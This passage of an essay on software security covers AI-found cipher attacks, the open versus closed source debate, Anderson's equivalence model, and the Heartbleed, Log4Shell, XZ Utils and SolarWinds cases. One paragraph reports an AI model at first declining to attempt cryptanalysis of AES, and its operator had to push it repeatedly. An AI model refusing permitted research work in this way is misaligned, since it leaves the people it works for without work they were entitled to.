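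Headlines made Anthropic's second result, on AES, sound more alarming than it was. The model improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the ten it uses with 128-bit keys. Such attacks store a huge table of partial results and then look for a match. The previous best attack had to repeat each search for 256 possible values of an unknown byte. The model found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same whatever the byte's value, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. This and some other improvements made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

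It still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, that would take

$$\frac{2^{105}}{10^{12}}\approx4\times10^{19}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 1.3 trillion years. Analysts had already reached seven rounds when NIST chose Rijndael, with an attack that took about 2¹²⁰ operations. The new one takes about 2⁸⁹. In a quarter of a century, then, people and machines have made this kind of attack about two billion times cheaper without extending it to an eighth round. Aumasson thinks that the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

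Later results follow the same pattern. In November, *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* reported thirteen practical attacks that AI agents had found on shortened versions of AES and of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard. One solved a public challenge that had been open for fifteen years. The AES attacks find collisions (two inputs that give the same output) in hash functions built from the cipher, but they do not recover anyone's key.

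| Target | What the AI attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256, a challenge version | Recovers the key in under four hours |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Faster key recovery on paper, but impossible in practice |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | Recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent | 6 of 32 rounds | Practical key recovery |
| Keccak | Up to 6 rounds; SHA-3 uses 24 | Practical collisions |
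| AES-128 as a hash function | Up to 7 of 10 rounds | Practical collisions |

None of these attacks works against a cipher in use at full strength. But the cost of searching for attacks with AI is falling quickly. The AI use for the thirteen results in November cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks, whereas each of Anthropic's two main results had cost about $100,000. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

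Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. The model took about a week to find the attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. An attack that can be run, like the one on HAWK-256, can be confirmed by checking that it produces the key, but nobody can run the AES attack in full. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested it instead. The program recovered all 50 keys that the researchers had planted, but it skipped the two stages that need too much computation to run at full scale. A computer-checked proof covers the method's central identity but not the whole attack.

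The model had at first declined to try, on the grounds that AES was the most-studied cipher of its kind and nothing easy was left to find. Its operator had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. Human analysts make the same judgement when choosing what to work on, so a cipher's reputation can discourage the scrutiny that is supposed to justify it. To track how well models do cryptanalysis, Anthropic and three universities released a set of test problems, CryptanalysisBench, which Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) called early but worth watching.

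Cryptography Engineering expects public-key methods to be more vulnerable to AI than ciphers like AES. A public-key method needs enough mathematical structure for the key's owner to reverse it, and people have thoroughly studied only a handful of suitable problems. A cipher's designers can keep mixing the data until no useful structure remains. On this view, the timing is fortunate because the world is only now moving to new public-key standards and can still easily discard a weak one.

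Ciphers that are already in use but little studied are a harder problem. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before it published, and nobody depended on the scheme. If a model breaks a cipher built into millions of radios or door locks, a month's notice will be far too short, as the experience of NXP's customers and the TETRA operators shows. Officials who worry about publishing the details would then have a strong case for delay. Anthropic has asked governments, companies and researchers to work out in advance what the finder of such a flaw should do.

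## Open-source software in government: the dispute of 2002–2009 and the evidence

The success of open contests for ciphers did not settle whether governments should trust open-source software. A full description of a cipher fits in a few dozen pages, and experts compete to break it, whereas an operating system has millions of lines of code, most of them tedious to read, and nobody can promise that a competent stranger will ever read a particular one. The programmer Eric Raymond thought that enough independent readers would find the flaws in public code. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes his slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In 2002 Microsoft argued in an American court that disclosure could endanger the country, and Pentagon officials were wondering whether to use Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, at all.

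### Microsoft's case against disclosure

The courts had found that Microsoft had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system. Microsoft settled with the Justice Department in November 2001, but nine states and the District of Columbia held out for tougher terms. They wanted Microsoft to disclose more about its APIs (the commands through which other programs use Windows) and its protocols (the rules by which computers exchange messages), so that rivals could write software that worked with Windows. Jim Allchin, the Microsoft executive in charge of platforms, testified against these disclosures in May 2002. The dispute was mainly about these interfaces, and the states were not asking Microsoft to publish the whole source code of Windows.

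Allchin wrote that it was "no exaggeration to say that the national security is also implicated" by hackers' attempts to break into networks, since American forces in Afghanistan used computers running Windows. Unlike the states' proposal, the federal settlement let Microsoft withhold anything whose disclosure would compromise security. Carlson (2002) reported in *Error in MS Protocol Could Compromise Security* that Allchin, under questioning, said Microsoft had already picked out one protocol and two APIs to withhold. The protocol was part of a Windows feature called Message Queuing and contained a coding mistake, so disclosing the protocol would endanger the companies using it. Allchin added that it bothered him to have mentioned it.

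Allchin was right that describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the flaw was on customers' computers whether or not anyone described the protocol, and Microsoft could have fixed it before publishing the protocol. The states' lawyer pointed out that Microsoft alone would decide what to withhold and would not have to announce it. Microsoft had already abused a monopoly and had an obvious reason to interpret such an exemption broadly. Even Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, disagreed with Allchin. He had said in a deposition that the company needed to withhold only cryptographic keys and their locations, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

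Craig Mundie, one of Microsoft's chief technical officers, made a better case the following month at a conference in Toulouse. In *Security*, Mundie (2002) denied that Microsoft believed in security through obscurity, and said that organisations in more than 30 countries could already review the Windows source code. He argued that publishing code to everyone is a "double-edged sword" whose overall effect on security is neutral. A company could get the benefit of many readers and avoid much of the risk by showing the code only to readers it trusted. Microsoft soon extended this approach to foreign governments, which had to sign strict confidentiality agreements, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft to Open Windows Code to Foreign Governments*.

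Mundie's best point was that programmers mostly use their access to public code to change it and rarely to check its security. A study of 100 mature open-source projects had found an average of four developers on each. Mundie's own remedy also has a weakness, because the company chooses who can read the code, and a reader who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot warn other customers. But he had conceded that it is useful for outsiders to read code, which Allchin's testimony had hardly suggested.

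The Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a Washington think tank, published a much cruder paper that June. Most of it attacked the GPL, Linux's licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the modified code. According to eWeek's *White Paper Attacks GPL*, the paper also called government use of software in the public domain "exceptionally risky". (Open-source software is generally not in the public domain, because its authors keep the copyright and license it.) On security, the paper argued that would-be hackers can study public code closely for vulnerabilities, which is true, but everyone else can study it too.

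Microsoft confirmed that it helped to fund the institution, according to a *Wired* story excerpted in Webster (2002). This does not prove that Microsoft commissioned the paper. The funding is a good reason to check the paper's claims, but it does not make them false. Hobbs was right about Chubb's locks even though he was selling locks himself.

### MITRE's survey of the Defense Department

Microsoft was also talking to the Pentagon. *Open-Source Fight Flares At Pentagon* (Krim, 2002) quoted a military source who described a "barrage" of contacts in which the company said that open-source software threatened security and Microsoft's intellectual property. Microsoft denied asking for a ban or focusing on security flaws.

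MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, had meanwhile emailed people across the department to ask what open-source software they used. Its *Use of Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS)* (2003) lists 115 applications and 251 examples of their use, collected in two weeks. Forty-four of the applications had security uses. MITRE then considered what would happen if the department banned them all.

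It predicted that a ban would do the most harm at first. The department would lose OpenBSD, an operating system that some units relied on to protect their networks. Those units would also lose the tools they used to look for weaknesses, while attackers would keep theirs. The department could no longer change code itself during an attack and would have to wait for a supplier. A strictly enforced ban would temporarily shut down many of its web services, and might technically cover Microsoft Office, which contained an open-source component for compressing data. Security would then probably improve gradually as commercial suppliers fixed flaws that the banned products had not had. Costs would jump, fall back, and then perhaps rise again as suppliers faced less competition.

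MITRE gave no dollar figures for these effects and called its chart of them a "notional estimate". The survey was not a random sample, so it cannot show how common open-source software was, though MITRE reasonably thought the survey had found only a small part of the total. The survey is good evidence that a ban would have been disruptive, but weaker evidence that public scrutiny had made the software safe, because most of the users it found ran the programs without looking at the source code.

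The survey also found that uncertainty about the rules had some of the same effects as a ban. Most of the department neither approved nor disapproved of open-source software. Some administrators avoided Apache, a widely used open-source web server with a good security record, because they were unsure whether they were allowed to run it. Some developers kept quiet about using open-source products for fear that a superior would tell them to stop.

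### Three Pentagon memoranda and the British guidance

John Stenbit, the department's chief information officer, thought the general argument was academic and said that what mattered was the security of the particular software. His memorandum of 28 May 2003 held open-source software to the same security and licensing rules as commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *Stenbit tells open-source users* (2003). InternetNews' *Defense Department Issues Open Source Policy* reported that the memorandum eased fears of a ban on the GPL. But the rules required official security validation, which a company pays for because it hopes to sell the product. A group of volunteers may have neither the money nor anyone to do the paperwork. A year before the memorandum, Stenbit told Krim that he had not heard of any open-source software that had been through the testing.

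Six years later the department had to clarify its policy again. Wennergren (2009) said in *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)* that misconceptions about existing rules had hampered the use of open-source software. One rule restricted programs that came without a warranty or source code, because the government could not inspect or repair them. Some officials had read this as forbidding open-source software, although the government could inspect and repair such software better than most of what it bought. Wheeler (2009), who helped with the memorandum and had long campaigned for open-source software, recalls in *New DoD memo on Open Source Software* that the memorandum took more than 18 months to produce, although it created no new policy.

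According to the memorandum, continuous public review "supports software reliability and security efforts" by finding defects that a small team might miss. Daniel Risacher, who helped write the memorandum, had wanted to say that open-source software is often more secure. He told a conference that this claim was too sweeping for the final draft (Nextgov's *Defense*, 2009), and he looked for a weaker one that was true.

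By 2022 the department's worries had changed. Sherman (2022), in *Software Development and Open Source Software*, names two fundamental concerns. Adversaries might slip malicious code into a public project that the military relies on, as someone later tried to do with XZ Utils, and the department might give away important innovations by publishing its own code carelessly. Neither is the old fear that attackers will find flaws by reading the code. The second is closer to Admiral Inman's worry in the 1970s about who would get good ciphers. Sherman's answer was to keep the novel military parts of a system in separate modules and protect those. Most other software written for the department, outside national security systems, was to be open by default.

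British officials reached a similar position. In 2016 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds government websites, told departments to publish their new source code. It expanded its security advice the next year after officials raised concerns. *Making source code open and reusable* says that very little code must stay closed. Departments must keep keys and passwords out of the code, and may hide some code, such as the rules for detecting fraud. The exception for fraud rules is sensible because publishing them would help fraudsters without helping outsiders find flaws. If a benefits office checks every claim above £500, a fraudster who reads the rule will claim £499, even though the code works as intended.

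The overall message, as UKAuthority summarised it, was that open code can be just as secure as closed code if its owners take the right steps. Anna Shipman of GDS compared it to a padlock, which stays secure although everyone knows how padlocks work. *Don't be afraid to code in the open* (2017), published by GDS, adds that GDS still paid experts to attack its code. This was wise, because someone who knows how a padlock works may be able to open it without a key, as Hobbs did with Bramah's. British guidance from 2026, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, still makes openness the default but calls for each publication to be a deliberate decision.

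### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who co-designed the cipher Serpent, spoke at the same Toulouse conference as Mundie. His paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, annoyed people on both sides. It argued that under the usual assumptions about how testing improves software, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose flaw number $i$ has a small chance $E_i$ of showing up in any one random test. After $t$ tests, the chance that nobody has found it is $e^{-E_i t}$. The expected rate at which the next test runs into one of the remaining flaws is therefore

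$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i e^{-E_i t}\approx \frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with, and a lower $K$ is better. Any single flaw becomes exponentially less likely to survive as testing goes on. But a large program has flaws of every degree of rarity, so when testers have cleared out the common ones they are left looking for rarer and rarer ones. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

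Now hide the source code, and suppose that this makes flaws $\lambda$ times harder to find. If only attackers lose access, their rate of success falls to $K/\lambda t$, which is what officials have in mind when they favour secrecy. If the defenders have been working without the code as well, their $t$ tests were worth only $t/\lambda$. They have left behind more flaws, and an attacker working under the same handicap finds them at the rate

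$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\times\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}.$$

The two effects of secrecy cancel out.

As an example with invented figures, suppose $K$ is 10, an hour's work counts as one test, and the defenders put in 10,000 hours. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the paper, cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software, so this example uses 5.

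| Who can read the code | What the defenders' 10,000 hours are worth | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| All the defenders but no attackers | 10,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Nobody who is testing or attacking | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Staff who do 2,000 of the 10,000 hours | 3,600 hours | 1,800 hours |

The last row is the most realistic for a commercial product, and secrecy still helps somewhat there. Anderson thought the advantage would usually be small, because a large product may have dozens of testers on staff and tens of thousands of outsiders trying it without the code. The advantage would also disappear if publication attracted enough extra work from defenders. In this example, an open product would do as well as the closed one if its defenders put in 18,000 hours. But a small project gains nothing from publishing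 its code if nobody reads it, and a company that pays skilled people to read its code may be better off keeping it closed.

The result assumes that there are enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson never thought real software met these conditions, and he was trying to draw attention to the ways it doesn't.

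Immediate repair is the least realistic of these assumptions. IBM typically fixed a fault in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's group once gave a supplier a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the supplier spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Customers also delay installing patches, because a patch can stop an important system from working. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, an attacker can quickly check Linux's code to see whether it applies, while trying it on Windows takes more work, so openness is a disadvantage until users have installed the repair.

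Flaws are not always independent either. Banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs, and for about twenty years few people outside the industry looked at their rather obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had probably delayed the first attack, but it had also let related flaws build up.

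Openness can change $K$ and $t$ themselves. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work, and users of open software may be better at reporting problems. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users to test it. He inferred that better code or more effective testing made up for Linux's smaller number of users. The comparison is suggestive at best, since Windows also attracted more people who wanted to break it.

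Attackers can also concentrate on one place, while defenders have to cover everything. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw, and can find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's is one in a thousand. Defenders face this disadvantage whether or not the code is public. Park and Park's model favours openness because, unlike Anderson's, it does not assume that attackers and defenders are equally motivated.

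### Comparing open and closed programs

No one could tell from theory alone which of these effects was largest, and in 2002 there was little evidence. Dorothy Denning, who had helped to review Skipjack, told Krim that she had "never seen a systematic study that showed open source to be more secure". The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Software and Open Source Issues* (2003) reported that some experts thought it impossible to call either open-source or proprietary software inherently more secure.

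Counting published vulnerabilities is the obvious way to compare the security of open and closed software, but the counts are hard to interpret. Mundie counted 60 for Windows and 68 for Linux in the year to May 2002. He admitted that the Windows count included its browser and web server, while the Linux count left out Apache. Even if the lists covered the same components, a program with forty known flaws may be less secure than one with ten, or four times as many people may have looked for flaws in it. If publishing source code works as its supporters hope, it should raise the count at first, because readers will find more of the existing flaws.

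Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had used a better method before the dispute began. During a storm, noise on his telephone line added stray characters to what he typed, and many programs crashed. He and his colleagues then deliberately fed random characters to almost 90 standard utilities on seven versions of Unix, and reported in 1990 that between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung. When they repeated the tests in 1995, the seven commercial systems had an average failure rate of 23 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Linux and 6 per cent for the free utilities from the GNU project.

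Every program went through the same testing, so these rates do not depend on how many people had looked for faults. They are the clearest early result in favour of open software, but Miller was measuring reliability rather than security. A crash on random input often comes from the kind of mistake that attackers exploit, but they may not be able to exploit that particular one. The free programs were also newer than many of the commercial ones, and GNU's programmers had a rule against fixed limits on the length of input, which would help in this test whether or not the code was public. When Miller and two colleagues ran the tests again around 2020, 9 of 74 utilities (12 per cent) failed on Linux, a slightly worse rate than in 1995, after another 25 years of public scrutiny.

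In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether scrutiny leaves a program with fewer flaws. They traced vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years and fifteen releases back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 62 per cent were already in the code at the start of that period. People found these old flaws less often over time, which suggests that the code was getting safer. But the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers are famous for reviewing their code for security. To Schryen, this seems to refute Raymond's slogan. It does refute the idea that readers find flaws quickly, although the study did not compare OpenBSD with a closed system, and OpenBSD's flaws might have lasted even longer if outsiders could not read the code.

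Schryen directly compared eight open-source and nine closed packages, including operating systems, browsers and office programs, using a US government database and his own records of patches. The two groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerabilities came to light or in how developers patched them. An earlier version, by Schryen and Rich (2010), attributes the differences in severity mainly to the type of application, and the differences in patching to the particular developers' policies. With only seventeen packages, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it relied on published flaws, which was also a problem with Mundie's count. Still, if openness alone decided how secure software is, one would expect a comparison like this to show it, and none of these studies does.

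### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, had argued that disclosing flaws might do more harm than good. If a program has many flaws, fixing one hardly improves it, but announcing it makes every unpatched computer easy to attack. Ozment and Schechter's result weakens this argument a little, because the number of flaws left in OpenBSD did seem to be falling.

The opposing argument is that software makers do little about flaws until somebody threatens to publish them. Ashish Arora and colleagues tested this in 2010 with records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They compared how quickly makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They found that open-source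 developers released patches faster than closed-source developers, whereas Schryen found no significant difference. The two studies used different products and records, so it is hard to say which is right.

More recent figures from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and others' software, also favour open source. The team normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. For flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021, Linux's developers took 25 days on average to produce a fix, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. This comparison is fairer than most because the same team reported all the flaws under the same deadline. But the sample included only 25 Linux flaws, and a fix to Linux's public code still has to reach the machines that run it.

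Attackers can also read open-source patches. Sam Ransbotham, a business-school researcher, examined two years of records, containing 400 million alerts, from 960 clients of a company that monitors networks for intrusions. LinuxInsider reported in 2010 that attempts to exploit flaws came three days sooner for open-source products than for closed-source ones. This is probably because a public patch shows which lines were wrong, while attackers of a closed program have to work that out from the altered software. Three days make little difference to an agency that takes months to install its patches, but they matter more to one that could install them in a week.

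## Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils: flaws that public code did not prevent

Three well-known failures help explain how a serious flaw can sit in public code for years without anyone noticing, which statistical comparisons of open and closed software cannot explain. Heartbleed, announced in 2014, let attackers read the memory of many secure websites. Log4Shell, announced in 2021, let them take over a server by getting it to record a line of text. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include.

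### Raymond's claim about users and testers

Eric Raymond summarized the many-eyes claim in the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He put it more carefully in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, where he wrote that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told him that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

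Raymond was thinking of a program's users as much as the people who read its code. Each new user uses the program in a slightly different way, so more users run into more faults, and those who can read the code can help explain them. His evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without crashing, even though many people had worked on it.

Having many satisfied users is evidence about a program's reliability, but those users may be no help in finding its vulnerabilities. People notice and report a fault that crashes a program, while a vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone looks for it.

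### Heartbleed's missing length check

Many web servers use the OpenSSL library to encrypt connections. It includes a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that the other is still there. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message's actual length.

| | Message sent | Stated length | Server's reply |
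|---|---|---|---|
| Honest request | bird | 4 | bird |
| Attacker's request | bird | 500 | bird, followed by the next 496 bytes in the server's memory |

An attacker could state a length of up to 65,535 bytes, so each request could collect about 64 kilobytes of memory, and there was no limit on the number of requests. That memory might contain other people's passwords, or the private key that would let the attacker impersonate the website. The patch discards any request whose stated length exceeds the message's real length.

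OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat code on 31 December 2011 and announced the flaw on 7 April 2014, so anyone could have inspected the flawed code for more than two years. A doctoral student had written the code, and one of the core developers had reviewed it without noticing the missing check. Neel Mehta, a security specialist at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the flaw was not especially hard for specialists to find when they were paid to look.

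*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. The range is wide because many sites installed the patch before anyone could test them. Netcraft, which surveys the whole web, found the heartbeat feature switched on at 17.5 per cent of encrypted sites.

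What happened next gives some support to officials who worry about disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it. The 500 most popular sites had all installed the patch within 48 hours, while 3 per cent of the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Many sites also failed to replace keys that attackers might have copied. Only a tenth of those still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and one in seven of those that did kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless.

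Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote that April that the project had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus income from contracts. Some of the world's richest companies relied on its code. The code was public but largely unread, and each company could assume that another had checked it.

### How Log4Shell turned text into a program

Programs keep logs of events such as failed logins. Many Java programs do this with a free component called Log4j, which could replace certain codes in a log entry with information such as the current date. In July 2013, its volunteers accepted a contributor's patch that let these codes fetch information through JNDI, Java's standard system for looking things up, including on other computers.

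Log4j acted on such codes in any text it logged, even text from a stranger. Suppose a website records failed logins, and an attacker enters, instead of a username, a code that makes Log4j look something up on his server. When the website logs the failed attempt, Log4j contacts that server, which supplies a program that the website's computer then runs. The attacker does not need a password, and nobody at the website has to click on anything.

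The feature was public for more than eight years before an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the danger in November 2021. At a leading security conference in 2016, two researchers had explained how to attack Java programs through JNDI, but apparently nobody told Log4j's developers that the attack applied to their software.

The US government asked a panel of officials and industry specialists to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concludes that a reviewer who understood the security risks of JNDI could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. Log4j's developers told the board that automated testing would have missed the flaw. The board did not think the developers were careless. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, had clear rules for vetting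 code, and it began work on a fix within days.

But working in public may have made the repair more dangerous. Apache's developers discussed the change openly from 29 November and posted a test version on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security firm published a warning with a partly obscured picture of an attack, and Apache had to rush out the finished patch. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the firm had learned of the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this.

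Many organisations did not know whether they used Log4j, because other programs contained it and nobody kept a list. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, or about sixteen years of one person's working time. A few weeks of a specialist's time in 2013 could have avoided this work, but only if somebody had known to spend them on this feature of this component rather than on any of thousands of others. The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted, and the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

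### The back door in XZ Utils

XZ Utils had one maintainer, Lasse Collin. Late in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, other accounts, apparently fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that he had been having mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By 2023, Tan was publishing releases. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name, though many people suspect a government because of the patience involved.

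In February 2024, a little over two years after Tan's first contribution, a new release contained a back door. Most of it was in two compressed files in the project's public repository that looked like test data. A compression tool needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, so nobody would expect to make sense of them. The instruction that unpacked them was only in the release archive, the packaged copy from which Linux distributions normally build the program, so someone who read the repository carefully would not have found the whole back door. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported at the time that the repository showed nothing amiss.

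The back door targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils, but Debian and some other Linux distributions modify it to work with a system component that loads the XZ library. The back door used this connection to replace a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a login key. Analysts later found that it would run only commands signed with the attacker's secret key, so other people could study it but not use it, as with Dual_EC_DRBG.

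Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. A tool for finding memory errors had also produced odd warnings. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. Few distributions had adopted the affected release by then, and most of those only in test versions.

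Freund was the kind of user that Raymond had in mind. He ran into a fault by using the software in an unusual way and could trace the cause because he had the code. His discovery is the best evidence for the many-eyes claim in the three cases, but it depended on a lot of luck. The delay came from the way the back door searched the computer's memory, and a faster search might have gone unnoticed.

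Openness also gave the attacker an opportunity, because anyone could offer to help XZ Utils and a tired volunteer had good reason to accept. Public scrutiny of code mostly protects against honest mistakes, but Tan knew where people would look and put the crucial instruction somewhere else.

### SolarWinds, WannaCry and other failures of closed software

Attackers have put back doors in closed software too. In 2020 intruders broke into SolarWinds, which sold network-management software, and altered its program while the company was building it. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers downloaded the altered updates, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a theft from its own network.

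In the SolarWinds attack, as with XZ Utils, the malicious code was in the product customers received but not in the source code the developers kept. It went unnoticed for about nine months after the first altered updates, compared with five weeks for the XZ back door. SolarWinds' customers had no source code to compare with the program they received. That probably made discovery harder, but two cases are too few to show how much.

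Closed code can also hide ordinary mistakes for a long time. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread in May 2017, used a flaw in Windows file sharing. The flaw went back at least to Windows XP in 2001, so it had lasted longer than Heartbleed and Log4Shell combined. The NSA had found it and kept it for its own use until somebody leaked the agency's attack tool. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, partly because victims had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

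Heartbleed did not affect Microsoft's web server, which used the company's own encryption library. Seven months later Microsoft had to patch that library too, because a flaw in it could let an attacker run programs on the server. A closed program's patches can also reveal its flaws. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, attackers in 2022 studied updates from the software company VMware and worked out within 48 hours how to exploit the flaws those updates fixed.

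These cases rule out the simple view that Heartbleed or the XZ Utils backdoor happened because the code was public. Like the broken secret ciphers, they don't show how often open or closed systems fail.

### Paying maintainers

The main policy response to these failures was to get more people to look after public code, not to hide it. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon to pledge $100,000 each a year for three years to a fund for neglected projects. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. In 2022 the fund's successor, the Open Source Security Foundation, drew up a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and companies initially pledged $30 million towards it. That same year, Germany created a public fund that pays maintainers directly.

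The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended more investment in open-source security and a trial of maintenance support for software that critical services rely on. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a plan to identify the open-source programs federal agencies depended on and work with their maintainers. The plan was useful, but it mostly offered coordination rather than salaries. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the review board's members.

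Funding would probably have helped most with flaws like Heartbleed and Log4Shell, where a competent reviewer had a reasonable chance of spotting the mistake. It is a less obvious remedy for XZ Utils, because a grant for a second maintainer could have gone to Tan, who was seeking that role. Distributions could have avoided this particular back door by building the program directly from the public repository, which lacked the instruction to unpack the malicious code.

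### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of the responsibility on companies that make money from software. A manufacturer that sells a product containing software in the EU will have to take due care over its components, including open-source ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

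The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send further details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Jones Day (2026) notes that the rules also cover products already on the market. However, on ComplexDiscovery's reading of the law in *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*, fines are possible only from December 2027.

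While the law was being drafted, security specialists objected that governments would collect details of unrepaired flaws and might exploit them or let them be stolen. After Log4Shell, the Cyber Safety Review Board had raised a similar concern about China's reporting rules. The EU's rule covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using, and authorities can delay sharing the details in some cases. These limits reduce the danger, but a thief who broke into the reporting system could still learn about flaws that few other attackers knew.

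The law does not cover volunteers who contribute to projects they are not responsible for, or software its makers do not earn money from. It has a separate category, the "open-source software steward", for foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators, but the European Commission says they cannot be fined. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting system, stewards' reporting duties begin only in December 2027.

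The Apache Software Foundation looks like the sort of steward the EU had in mind, but a one-person hobby project like XZ Utils does not. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most open-source projects have no steward. For these projects, the law relies on manufacturers to check the components they use. It also lets the Commission set up voluntary security assessments of open-source software, which might give manufacturers a way to share the cost. Manufacturers could pay maintainers to do the work or use AI models to look for flaws. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) reports that NHS England withdrew much of its public code in 2026 because it was worried about AI models' ability to find flaws.

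## NHS England's withdrawal of public code in 2026

NHS England runs national digital services for England's public health service, and for years it published much of their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. In spring 2026 it told staff to hide that code because AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities. People had long worried that attackers would read public code, though by 2022 the Pentagon was focused on other concerns. But by 2026 a model could read all of the code, most of which would have been too tedious for attackers or defenders to read in 2002.

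### From the deleted policy pages to the guidance of 29 April

NHS England's retreat from open source may have begun before the appearance of the AI model that officials blamed for it. *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (Digital Health News, December 2025) reported that the organisation had deleted its open-source policy from its websites. A spokesperson called this a routine clean-up and said the policies had lapsed in 2021, when NHSX, a digital unit, merged into other bodies. But a source working with NHS England said the reasons were security and a lack of staff to maintain open software.

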